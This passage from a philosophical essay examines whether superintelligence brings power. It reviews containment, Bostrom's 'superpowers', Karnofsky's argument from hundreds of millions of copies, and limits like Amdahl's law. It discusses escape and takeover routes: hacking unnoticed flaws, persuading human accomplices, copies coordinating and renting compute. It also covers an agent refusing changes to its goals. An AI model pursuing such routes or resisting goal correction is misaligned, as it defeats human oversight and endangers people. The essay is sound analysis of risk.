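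The same standard counts against one of his own remarks. He says he is interested in intelligence "powerful enough" that it no longer matters whether anyone calls it intelligent. His example is a machine that can build a Dyson sphere, a structure that encloses a star to collect its energy. Such a machine is certainly powerful, but selecting machines by this test assumes the power that the carrying claim is supposed to explain.

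### Doing without a single capacity

Chalmers shows in *The Singularity* that the argument for an intelligence explosion can be made without the word "intelligence". It requires a capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. People must be able to create a system with more G than they have. There must also be a capacity H that people care about and that always increases when G increases enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning ability. If these conditions hold and nothing interferes, both capacities will explode.

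Chalmers lists several capacities as reasons to care, including doing science, creating weapons, being happy and taking over the world. He says that whether each one correlates with a self-amplifying capacity is a substantive question, and he warns that correlations found in humans might not hold in artificial systems. If H is the capacity to take over the world, his condition is related to the carrying claim, and on his account the condition cannot be true by definition.

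Chalmers makes two points that help defend the carrying claim. First, the correlation need only hold for one type of system that people could build. Second, G need not produce H directly, as long as it produces the ability to create *other* systems with H. An AI that was very bad at politics might still be good at designing one that was skilled at it. But the first point supports only a claim about some AIs, while the carrying claim is about every sufficiently intelligent one. As for the second, the AI would still need the means to get its design built.

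### Ability and opportunity

Danaher understands power as "the capacity to act in the real world", which is ambiguous. A concert pianist on a desert island without a piano can play in one sense but not in another. Philosophers often describe this as the difference between a general ability, which the pianist keeps, and a specific ability, which also requires the opportunity to use it. The political theorist Peter Morriss similarly distinguishes "ability" from "ableness", which is what a person can do in their actual circumstances.

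The carrying claim is much more plausible for general ability than for ableness, which also requires opportunity. A superintelligence in a sealed room might have every skill needed to run a company or win a war, just as the pianist has every skill needed for a sonata. If that is all "the ability to realise its goals" means, the claim comes close to being true by definition. But the strong inevitability thesis is alarming only if the machine has ableness. An argument that people are in danger must therefore show that the machine would have the opportunity to use its skills, as well as the skills themselves.

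Chalmers notes the same distinction in a footnote about defeaters. He says the line is blurry between circumstances that stop someone from exercising a capacity and circumstances that mean they never had it. A lack of resources could be either. He says this matters little for his purposes, and he is right, because he is asking whether AI+ will be created at all. But it matters a great deal for containment, which consists entirely of making the circumstances unfavourable.

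### A measure of power that holds skill constant

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a mathematical definition of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. Their measure, which they write as POWER, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

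Here s is the state the agent is in. R is a goal, expressed as a reward for being in each state, and E is an average over many possible goals. V*(s, γ) is the reward the agent would expect from s onwards if it always chose the best action. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over being in s already. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a kind of average per step, so it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

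Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there, the POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. If it can visit the other state only on every second step, the POWER is between 1/2 and 2/3.

POWER is a property of a state, and its calculation assumes perfect choices. Two agents in the same state therefore have the same POWER, however intelligent they are, although the less intelligent one will make worse use of it. Intelligence cannot raise the POWER of a state, but it can help an agent move to a state with more. On this measure, being more intelligent does not in itself mean being more powerful.

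POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be in the shutdown state, that state has the greatest POWER. The carrying claim is about a machine's ability to realise its *own* goals, which might need very few options or very many.

### An illustration with k options

A simpler example, which is not a model of any real AI, illustrates how intelligence and opportunity combine. An agent chooses once among k outcomes, each of which lasts forever and has a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that chooses at random can expect a value of 1/2, however many outcomes there are. An agent that always picks the best outcome can expect k/(k + 1), which follows from the fact that the chance of all k values being below x is xᵏ. The table also includes an agent that picks the best outcome half the time and chooses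 at random otherwise.

| Options (k) | Random chooser | Half-skilled chooser | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

With only one option, intelligence adds nothing. With three options, perfect choice scores 1/4 higher than random choice, and with ten it scores about 0.41 higher. Having more options doesn't help the random chooser. The half-skilled chooser with ten options does better than the perfect chooser with two. A defender of containment hopes to create this kind of situation, where people of limited intelligence have many options and a superintelligence has very few.

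The numbers may understate how much extra options matter. No outcome can be worth more than 1, so the eleventh option adds less than 0.01 for the perfect chooser. If one outcome in a thousand were worth a million times as much as the others, finding it would matter more than everything else. Escaping from confinement might be such an outcome for an AI with ambitious goals.

### Who counts the options?

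The obvious reply is that a more intelligent agent finds options its keepers overlooked, so k isn't fixed from outside. Yudkowsky makes a related point about nuclear piles. When physicists insert a neutron-absorbing rod, the uranium doesn't try to push it out, but economists expect a rational agent to look for a way around any obstacle.

This is the real point of dispute between the two theses, and the reply is partly right. The keepers can overlook options. If they believe that k is 1 when it is really 3, a perfect chooser that finds all three can expect 3/4, not the 1/2 they planned for. By Turner and colleagues' measure, the state had a POWER of 3/4 all along, and the keepers were mistaken about it.

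Some options also exist only for an agent clever enough to use them. Someone who can work out the combination to a safe has the option of opening it, while most people do not. Whether we describe this as more ability or more options, k can rise with intelligence even when nothing else about the situation changes.

However, the reply doesn't show that k always rises, or that it rises far enough. A person who works out the combination gains nothing if the safe is empty. A defender of the carrying claim would have to show that, with enough intelligence, a machine's options always come to include its goals, whatever position it starts from. A defender of containment has to show that people can build positions in which the machine's options stay few however intelligent it is. Both are claims about how many overlooked possibilities the world contains and how many of them people can close off, so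 neither follows from a definition.

Keepers also have trouble counting a machine's options in practice. A machine that can send a single message of 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and a space, has 27¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and many of the others would have the same effect on the reader, so the machine has far fewer outcomes than messages. But nobody can count the outcomes by checking the messages one at a time. The options are easy to count only if the machine produces no output, which makes it useless.

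### Do risk arguments use two senses of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. They reconstruct the argument from two premises, the orthogonality thesis and a "singularity claim" that AI may reach superintelligent levels, at which point humans lose control. In their view, the singularity claim requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals, while orthogonality requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means. If they are right, a generally intelligent machine would be out of control and a merely instrumental one could have any goal, but it wouldn't follow that any machine had both properties.

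Using a single sense of "intelligence" throughout would not fix the argument if its premises require different senses. The instrumental sense would leave the claim about losing control unsupported, and the general sense would do the same to the claim that any goal is possible.

One reply is that humans could also lose control to a machine without general intelligence. In his argument for orthogonality, Yudkowsky describes a system that can answer the factual question of which actions would lead to how many paperclips. Connecting its answers to something that carries out the action yielding the most paperclips would create an agent that pursues paperclips. Some of the relevant facts would be about how people behave and how they might try to stop it, so the agent could be hard to control without ever evaluating whether paperclips were worth having. If such an agent is possible, both premises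 can use the same sense of intelligence.

A different reply is that a dangerous machine would reflect on its goals but wouldn't change them. Yudkowsky argues that the paperclip agent would judge a change to its goals as it judges any other action, by the number of paperclips it could expect, and so would reject the change. Müller and Cannon could answer that this isn't reflection in their sense, because the agent never questions the standard it is using. That seems fair, but they then need a reason to think that a machine must reflect in this deeper way to outwit people.

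Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne avoid the problem by using two premises about power, neither of which depends on a definition of intelligence. But somebody still has to explain why AI systems would become powerful, and an explanation based on their intelligence raises the problem again.

I think the charge fails against the best versions of the risk argument, but Müller and Cannon are right that the word needs watching.

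The same mistake can occur in an argument for strong inevitability. Suppose somebody argues that people will build an AI more intelligent than any human, that a highly intelligent agent can achieve its goals, and that people will therefore build an AI that can achieve its goals. The evidence for the first step is likely to be about reasoning, such as results in mathematics or programming. The second step is true by definition only if "intelligent" means successful at achieving goals in the world. Yudkowsky's paperclip construction shows the gap between reasoning and achieving goals, because the system is an oracle AI until someone takes the separate step of connecting its answers to the means of acting on them.

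### How intelligent is "sufficiently" intelligent?

Even as a claim about the world, the carrying claim needs a threshold before anyone can test it. As Danaher words it, the claim is that there is *some* level of intelligence above which every AI can realise its goals. If engineers confine a brilliant machine and it never gets out, a defender can say that it wasn't intelligent enough. The defender can say the same about every later machine, so no number of failures could refute the claim. Success would then be the only evidence of sufficient intelligence, and the claim would be trivial.

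Chalmers guards against a similar problem in his own argument. He avoids defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. A defender of the carrying claim can likewise specify in advance a level of intelligence that doesn't depend on what the machine achieves in the world.

AI+ is an obvious candidate because it compares an agent with the most intelligent human, but it still requires a way to measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter's score is independent of success in any particular place, which is what the test needs, but nobody can calculate it exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as "only asymptotically computable", so building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that the ranking of two agents can depend on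 the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that determines how long each program is. They expect this to matter little for highly intelligent machines.

The weights are also disputable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, it is unclear why success in simple environments should count for so much more than success in complicated ones. A threshold on the score would then lose much of its meaning.

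A cruder threshold would be easier to use. One could give a machine many problems in science, planning and persuasion, compare its results with those of the best human experts, and set the pass mark before finding out what it could do in confinement. Persuasion would need care, because a test of it already measures some influence over people. A failure to escape would count against the claim that intelligence carries power only if the machine had passed the test and had a goal that gave it reason to escape. On Chalmers's account of capacities, a machine that stays confined might be able to escape but lack the motive.

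The claim also needs to specify which starting positions it covers. It is false as a claim about every possible position, because a machine with only one option can do nothing with its intelligence. It might well be true if limited to the positions in which people are likely to put a machine, but then it depends partly on what people do, not on intelligence alone.

Defenders of containment can make their thesis untestable in the same way. If they say that a *sufficiently* well-designed confinement would hold any AI, they can explain every escape as a fault in the design. Yudkowsky proposes that each side in the debate over the intelligence explosion formally state which possibilities it thinks historical observations have ruled out. Under a similar rule here, one side would name a level of intelligence and the other would describe a form of confinement, both before anyone runs the test.

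## Why might superior intelligence bring power with it?

No definition of superintelligence settles whether one could achieve its goals, so defenders of the claim that intelligence carries power need reasons based on how the world works. Writers on AI risk have offered four main ones: human dominance over other species, the skills a superintelligence would have, the options its keepers would overlook, and the number of copies that could run at once.

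An argument of this sort might support a universal law, a strong tendency or only a possibility. The law would be that every AI above some level of intelligence can achieve its goals, whatever position it starts from. The tendency would be that most such AIs can do so from the positions people are likely to put them in. The possibility would be that some AI could do so from some position. Danaher's carrying claim is a universal law, but his later doomsday argument requires only a strong tendency.

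### Humans and gorillas

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, points out that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws than humans, yet the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He traces this to a modest advantage in general intelligence, which allowed humans to develop language, technology and complex societies. He thinks the fate of humans would depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. The argument runs as follows:

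1. Humans dominate other animals because humans have more general intelligence.
2. A superintelligence would have much more general intelligence than humans.
3. An advantage in general intelligence would do for the machine what it did for humans.
4. So a superintelligence would be able to dominate humans.

Yudkowsky uses the same comparison to answer people who doubt that intellect alone could be dangerous. In *The Power of Intelligence*, published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), he quotes the saying that intelligence is no match for a gun and replies that humans started without guns or money and used their intelligence to create both. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume that a clever machine would lack them.

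In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that human-level intelligence achieves almost nothing without a culture. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from discoveries that many people have shared and saved up over generations, and from banks, messaging and other means of coordinating with strangers.

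The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Some of his best-known examples are European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for generations. The explorers were no less intelligent than the locals, but they didn't know how to find and prepare the local food.

Bostrom's figures fit this explanation well. In early prehistory, he writes, humanity needed about a million years to add enough productive capacity to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC it needed two centuries, and today it needs ninety minutes. The pace has risen more than a millionfold since 5000 BC, although human brains have hardly changed in that time. Part of the increase reflects population growth, which is also not a gain in individual intelligence.

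Bostrom says that greater intelligence lets humans transmit culture more efficiently, so that knowledge accumulates. A participant in *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's discussion of his chapter on the subject, asked why general intelligence should get the credit, since the decisive change might have been a more specific improvement in storing and communicating information. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, adds that the difference in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans was a step from zero to one, which cannot be repeated. If that step was the start of cumulative culture, an AI could not gain the same advantage over humans, who already have cumulative culture.

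The obvious reply is that an AI trained on humanity's writings would have it too, and so wouldn't start where Alice did. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would easily do better than humans at extracting information from the common stock and at coordinating. They might also take their own step from zero to one, because when one copy of a program learns a skill, its operators can give that skill to every other copy, whereas each human child has to learn to read from the beginning. If many systems share what they learn, the cultural objection could therefore strengthen the case for powerful AI.

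But culture gives people more than information. Bob can order his drinks because he has money, legal rights and a place in the economy. Grace notes that a person's power varies enormously with whether other people employ them, listen to them or elect them president, and that people may choose not to give AI systems such positions. If an AI's owners collect its earnings, its work doesn't make the AI richer. The passage about banknotes also leaves out this dependence on other people. If money exists because people go on believing in it, as Yudkowsky says, an AI could not create it alone.

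The comparison between species doesn't show that more intelligence always brings more power. Grace observes that elephants do not rule gnats, and do not obviously have more control over the environment. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who has criticized Bostrom, asked whether a superintelligence might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. Much larger brains evolved long before humans did, without bringing anything like human power.

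It is also hard to infer a strong tendency from a single case in which intelligence, language, culture and cooperation all developed together. The argument does show that a difference in minds, given enough time and the right conditions, can leave one kind of creature at the mercy of another. But it omits an advantage that Bostrom mentions straight after the gorillas: people get to build the machine, whereas gorillas had no say in what the first humans could reach.

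### Six cognitive superpowers

A second approach is to consider what a superintelligence could do. Bostrom lists six strategically important tasks and says that a system has a "superpower" if it excels sufficiently at one of them. He considers IQ scores of little use here because nobody would know what an AI with an IQ of 6,455 could achieve.

| Superpower | Skills | What it might bring |
|---|---|---|
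| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI programs and other ways of thinking | More intelligence, and skills the system lacked |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Distant goals, even against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Help from individuals, companies or states |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Computing power, money and control of equipment |
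| Technology research | Designing and modelling new technologies | Weapons, surveillance and other new tools |
| Economic productivity | Doing intellectual work that has economic value | Wealth, and the influence and hardware it buys |

An AI might not need all six abilities at the start. A system very good at amplifying intelligence but bad at politics could give itself political skill, much as Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity could produce some other capacity that people care about. Bostrom calls the abilities that a system could develop in this way its "indirect reach". A superb strategist could instead gain the abilities it lacked by making itself the system that human researchers most want to improve. *Superintelligence 8* also suggests that a persuasive system could win researchers' help, and that one good at business or hacking could raise the money to pay for it.

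Bostrom connects these skills with power through the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. By his definition, an agent has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", even if it never uses them. He suggests the United States may have had something like this, or been able to get it, while it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

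He thinks one AI project might gain such an advantage because a modest lead at the start could become an enormous difference in ability. In six technology races of the twentieth century, including those for nuclear weapons and satellites, the leader was between about one month and five years ahead of its nearest rival. Suppose each project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI began to drive most of its own improvement.

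Put together, these steps give the following argument:

1. A superintelligence would have at least one superpower and could use it to acquire the rest.
2. An agent with all six, and no comparable rival, could obtain the resources it lacked.
3. Such an agent would gain a decisive strategic advantage.
4. So a superintelligence without a comparable rival would be able to realise its goals.

The conclusion contains a condition about rivals because Bostrom defines superpowers relative to other agents. For example, an agent has the technology research superpower only if its research ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of global civilisation combined. Suppose human researchers have a combined ability of 100 units and an AI has 300, which gives it the superpower. If a second AI of the same ability appears, each AI faces 400 units and neither has the superpower, although the first is as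 intelligent as before. Equally intelligent machines can therefore have very different amounts of power depending on which other agents exist, so there is no universal law that a given level of intelligence brings a given level of power.

The definition is also very demanding. An AI+ could surpass every individual human and still be far less capable than civilisation as a whole. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that the arrival of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann did not make it quick. An AI somewhat more capable than von Neumann might have no superpowers at all. The argument from superpowers is therefore about AI++, and it applies to AI+ only when combined with the explosion thesis.

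Premise 2, which takes the machine from skills to resources, is the step most open to challenge. A machine that can design a weapon still needs a way to get it built, and one that is good at business still needs customers. Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence would at some point need an "actuator", meaning some way to affect the physical world, but replies that a very simple one would be enough. In a world full of laboratories, online services and people willing to work for money, an ordinary screen might suffice, because the machine could use it to recruit a human accomplice.

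This reply is strong against anyone who thinks a computer is harmless because it has no hands. People run companies and direct armies without leaving their desks, but they can do so because others read their messages and follow their instructions. The reply depends on somebody reading the screen, being open to persuasion, and not being stopped by anyone else from acting. Bostrom includes a similar condition when he says he expects a superintelligence to reshape the Earth's resources for its own ends "in the absence of effective safety measures arranged by humans in advance". A defender of the containment thesis claims that such measures are possible, and could accept almost everything else in his chapter.

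Bostrom is also unsure whether an AI might have some superpowers for a significant time without being able to acquire the others. A machine that excelled only at molecular design could invent remarkable things but lack the skills to get anyone to build them. He doubts that its abilities would stay so narrow, since even good engineering may require a wide range of other skills.

Under these conditions, the argument supports a strong tendency for superior intelligence to bring power. A machine would very probably get most of what it wanted if it was better than the rest of civilisation at persuasion, planning and invention, had no rival of its own kind, and was in ordinary contact with people. We can't infer from this what would happen to the same machine without that contact.

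A decisive strategic advantage isn't quite the same as the ability to achieve one's goals. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that it depends on an agent's situation, since a technology that could have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also suggests that domination may be much harder than destruction. An AI that wiped out both humanity and itself might have achieved its goal without dominating anything.

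### Moves that nobody can list

The argument from superpowers uses a list drawn up by a human, and a more intelligent agent might see possibilities that nobody has listed. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make this point with chess. Someone playing Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human player, can't predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win. The book also tells a story in which an AI called Sable escapes human control. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as an illustration, not a forecast, because they think a real superintelligence would find something better. Bostrom likewise says that any takeover scenario a human invents gives at best a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could succeed.

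Yudkowsky had already dramatised the idea in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story in which humans play the part of the confined AI. In their world, the average IQ would be 140 on today's scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, some stars begin to brighten and dim, and the changes turn out to be a message arriving slowly, bit by bit, from outside the universe. In the version that Arthur Frost wrote for Rational Animations, *That Alien Message* (2024), humans spend millions of years of their own time studying the aliens and their technology. According to a summary of that version, they exploit weaknesses in the aliens' systems and escape from the simulation where the aliens created them.

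The story is meant to show that intelligence can extract a great deal from very little evidence. According to *Seq Rerun That Alien Message*, a large team of physicists and cryptographers could work out principles on the order of Galileo's account of gravity from one or two frames of a picture. The story is also meant to show that a mind that thinks much faster than its keepers has time to examine every weakness before they notice anything.

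The story is an effective corrective to the assumption that a narrow channel must be safe. But the humans in it are a whole civilisation, so they have numbers, an accumulated culture and millions of years to spare as well as intelligence. The author also chose to give the aliens' systems weaknesses that the humans could reach, and if he had not, the same people would have stayed where they were.

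The argument behind the chess example and the story can be put like this:

1. People cannot list all the options open to an agent much more intelligent than they are.
2. Any plan to keep a superintelligence powerless depends on closing off the options that would give it power.
3. So people cannot rule out that a superintelligence would find an option they had left open.
4. So a superintelligence would find such an option.

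Statement 3 follows from the premises, at least if people have no way to close off options without listing them. Statement 4 doesn't follow from statement 3, because being unable to rule out a route reflects the limits of what people know and doesn't show that a route exists. Visitors to an unmapped cave can't rule out a second exit, and an expert caver would be more likely than they are to find one, but only if it exists.

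The chess prediction "I will lose" rests on more than "I can't predict its moves", so it is not a counterexample. We also know that both players start with the same pieces and that Stockfish has a long record of beating strong players from that position. If Stockfish had only a king and its opponent had a king and a queen, an ordinary club player could beat it without foreseeing anything brilliant, because Stockfish would have no brilliant moves to find. Confinement is an attempt to put a superintelligence in that kind of position, as the keepers in the earlier example with k options do when they try to leave it with very few.

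A defender of the argument can fill the gap with evidence that such positions are rare in practice. Holden Karnofsky writes in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that his impression is that computer security flaws are widespread and that reasonably competent people can find many of them. If human attackers regularly find flaws that human designers missed, a superintelligence presumably would too.

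If a system has m places where its designers might have left a usable flaw, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of containing one, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.999ᵐ. That is about 1 per cent if m is 10, about 10 per cent if m is 100, and about 63 per cent if m is 1,000. An AI that could find every flaw would therefore usually fail to escape from the simplest of these systems and usually escape from the most complicated, and further intelligence would not improve its chances. The flaws might not be independent, and nobody knows the true numbers, but the example explains why we can learn little about a small, carefully built system from experience with sprawling commercial networks.

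Critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concentrated on a related assumption, that AI capability will leap suddenly. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in Asterisk magazine, and the philosopher William MacAskill both objected that the book relies on this assumption without defending it enough. In chess, a weaker player who meets gradually stronger opponents can learn from each of them. Similarly, if AI systems improved in small steps, people might discover some of the overlooked options while the systems that found them were still too weak to exploit them fully. If one system jumped far ahead, people might get to study only one unforeseen move. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to a system strong enough to win, and that people would get only one attempt against such a system.

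On its own, the argument from unforeseen options supports only the claim that superior intelligence could bring power. Combined with evidence that large systems contain many flaws, it supports the claim that intelligence tends to bring power to AIs that people connect to such systems. Even the possibility matters in practice, because someone who can't rule out an escape has good reason not to switch on a superintelligence, just as an engineer wouldn't approve a bridge merely because nobody has proved that it will collapse. But a good reason for caution isn't evidence that intelligence carries power, and the book's title is a prediction, which can come true only if there is a route.

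### Many copies of an ordinary mind

Karnofsky thinks the focus on superintelligence distracts from a simpler danger. He argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if none ever became more capable than a skilled human working remotely from a computer, because there could be so many of them. By defeat, he literally means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

The numbers depend on the difference between the cost of training an AI and the cost of running it. Karnofsky adapts estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training the system takes about 10³⁰ basic arithmetical operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation that trained the system could therefore run it for

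10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

which is a little over 300 million years. In other words, the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The same computation might instead run 300,000 copies at a thousand times the speed, if the program can make use of the hardware in that way.

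These estimates are rough, and the result is simply the ratio between them. If running a copy cost ten times as much, there would be only 30 million copies. For Karnofsky, though, the figure is just a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to use it more efficiently. The argument is as follows:

1. Whoever trains the first human-level AI will be able to run hundreds of millions of copies of it.
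2. The copies could earn and discover enough to increase their numbers and resources until they rivalled humanity's.
3. A population with human skills, and with numbers and resources to rival humanity's, could defeat humanity if its members worked together to do so.
4. So AI systems could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than humans.

Karnofsky compares AI systems to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that frightening even if nobody on the planet were a genius.

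One objection is that humans can switch off the machines the copies run on. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the copies. But he expects that companies will by then have built AI systems into the whole economy because it is profitable, and that a large population of AIs could find human allies or other ways to secure computers that nobody would shut down. Even if people deliberately ran very few copies, he thinks a single AI that got free might multiply easily, because there would be a lot of computing power to rent and few other AIs competing for it.

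Karnofsky asks the reader to assume that the AI systems work together against humanity, and leaves why they would do so for later. This is a large assumption, since 300 million humans rarely agree on anything, but software might be different. Bostrom observes that human organisations suffer from disloyalty and conflicting interests, while the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own. A reader who commented on *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* similarly argued that thousands of nearly identical copies with shared goals could pursue them in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even detect. This makes coordination between copies of one system fairly plausible. It is less plausible for systems that rival companies have trained separately, and Karnofsky's reply to the hope that rival AIs would balance each other depends on these systems cooperating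 too.

Grace argues that whether AI systems could take over depends partly on how much intellectual work they can do in total and how much of it serves their own ends. They probably couldn't if all of them together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they matched a million modern civilisations. Between these extremes, a large population of AIs that spent nearly all its time on tasks people had set might have very little capacity left for anything else. This doesn't refute Karnofsky, but it means we can't assume that every copy running is working against humanity.

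Karnofsky's argument is probably the most persuasive of the four as a reason for concern, because it doesn't require AI to exceed human ability. It is also the worst argument for the claim that intelligence carries power. He writes that what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". Each of the 300 million copies is exactly as intelligent as one copy running alone on one computer, which is no more dangerous than a capable remote worker. The difference between the one copy and the 300 million is hardware, which people buy, install and supply with electricity.

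A defender of the claim that intelligence brings power could reply that the whole population counts as one very intelligent system, similar to what Bostrom calls a "collective superintelligence". But then adding computers increases the system's intelligence by definition, and the claim becomes that resources bring power.

So the argument from numbers supports a strong tendency for AI systems to become powerful if people run them in enormous numbers and the systems act together. It doesn't support a law connecting intelligence with power. The tendency could still support the strong inevitability thesis, which doesn't require an AI's power to come from its intelligence. If nobody can stop companies from running hundreds of millions of copies, an unfriendly AI might be unavoidably powerful even if each copy is no more intelligent than the people who installed it.

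## What can intelligence not achieve on its own?

Taken literally, the claim that intelligence carries power is false, because an AI might have an impossible goal, such as sending a message faster than light. A defender can reasonably exclude such goals. It is harder to say whether anything would stop a superintelligence from achieving possible goals that humans oppose. Several writers have described limits that hold for any mind, but such a limit counts against the claim only if the machine would meet it while seeking power and could not get around it.

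### Thinkism

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he asks what would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared on the internet, and answers "not much". He objects to a scenario in which the AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later has proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology.

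Kelly thinks this scenario confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could discover how cells age just by reading everything biologists have published and thinking hard, because the published results don't contain enough information. Someone has to run more experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

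This is a good objection to the scenario's timetable, but Kelly's examples all involve slow or expensive experiments. An AI looking for flaws in a computer program can test many of its ideas in a fraction of a second, so the objection is much weaker against an AI that gains power by hacking than against one that needs new biology. Kelly also accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science. He concludes that its discoveries wouldn't come instantly, which is compatible with their coming eventually.

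### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), offers a more general way to think about this, which he borrows from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help much. The marginal return to intelligence is likewise the extra amount that gets done when intelligence increases and everything else stays the same. Amodei lists five things that might limit it:

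- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow and people reply at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments hold back changes that would work technically.
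- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei wrote this list to estimate how quickly AI could do good, not to assess whether an AI could seize power. The difference matters most for the constraints from humans. He notes that an AI with good values wouldn't want to break laws or harm people. An unfriendly AI might be willing to do both, and then human constraints would limit it only where somebody enforced them.

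More thinking could have solved some problems sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but Amodei says it took another 25 years for people to realise it could be used to edit genes. He adds that the same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests that these depend more on skill than on long searches. He guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. Kelly starts from much the same limits on intelligence but tells his readers not to worry.

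Amodei also thinks most of the limits loosen with time. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the website LessWrong, one participant doubts that anyone can be sure a bottleneck can't be avoided. As with unforeseen options, this doubt doesn't show that it can be.

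Amodei's view of the limits does not seem to have changed much since. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeats that the physical world's response time might hold back a powerful AI. But he thinks a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of such an AI, would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He says it could take control of existing robots and vehicles, and that people already do plenty of things on behalf of others they have never met. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

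In a note to the 2024 essay, Amodei expected AI's work on improving AI to have a smaller effect than readers might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would limit the result. In 2026 he wrote that this feedback loop was speeding up and that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself. The statements differ in emphasis but are compatible, because machines could improve quickly while their effect on the outside world lagged behind. Still, Amodei clearly doesn't regard his list of limiting factors as protection against a takeover.

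### How much a bottleneck costs

Suppose that a fraction w of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments and the rest on thinking. If thinking becomes s times as fast and the waiting stays the same, the whole project becomes

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors would help. If w is a tenth, the result approaches 10 as s grows without limit. In other words, a ten-year project that includes one year of waiting can never take less than a year. The table gives the speed-up of the whole project for three values of w.

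| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When waiting takes up half the time a task requires, a mind that thinks ten times as fast gets most of the possible benefit, and further speed adds little.

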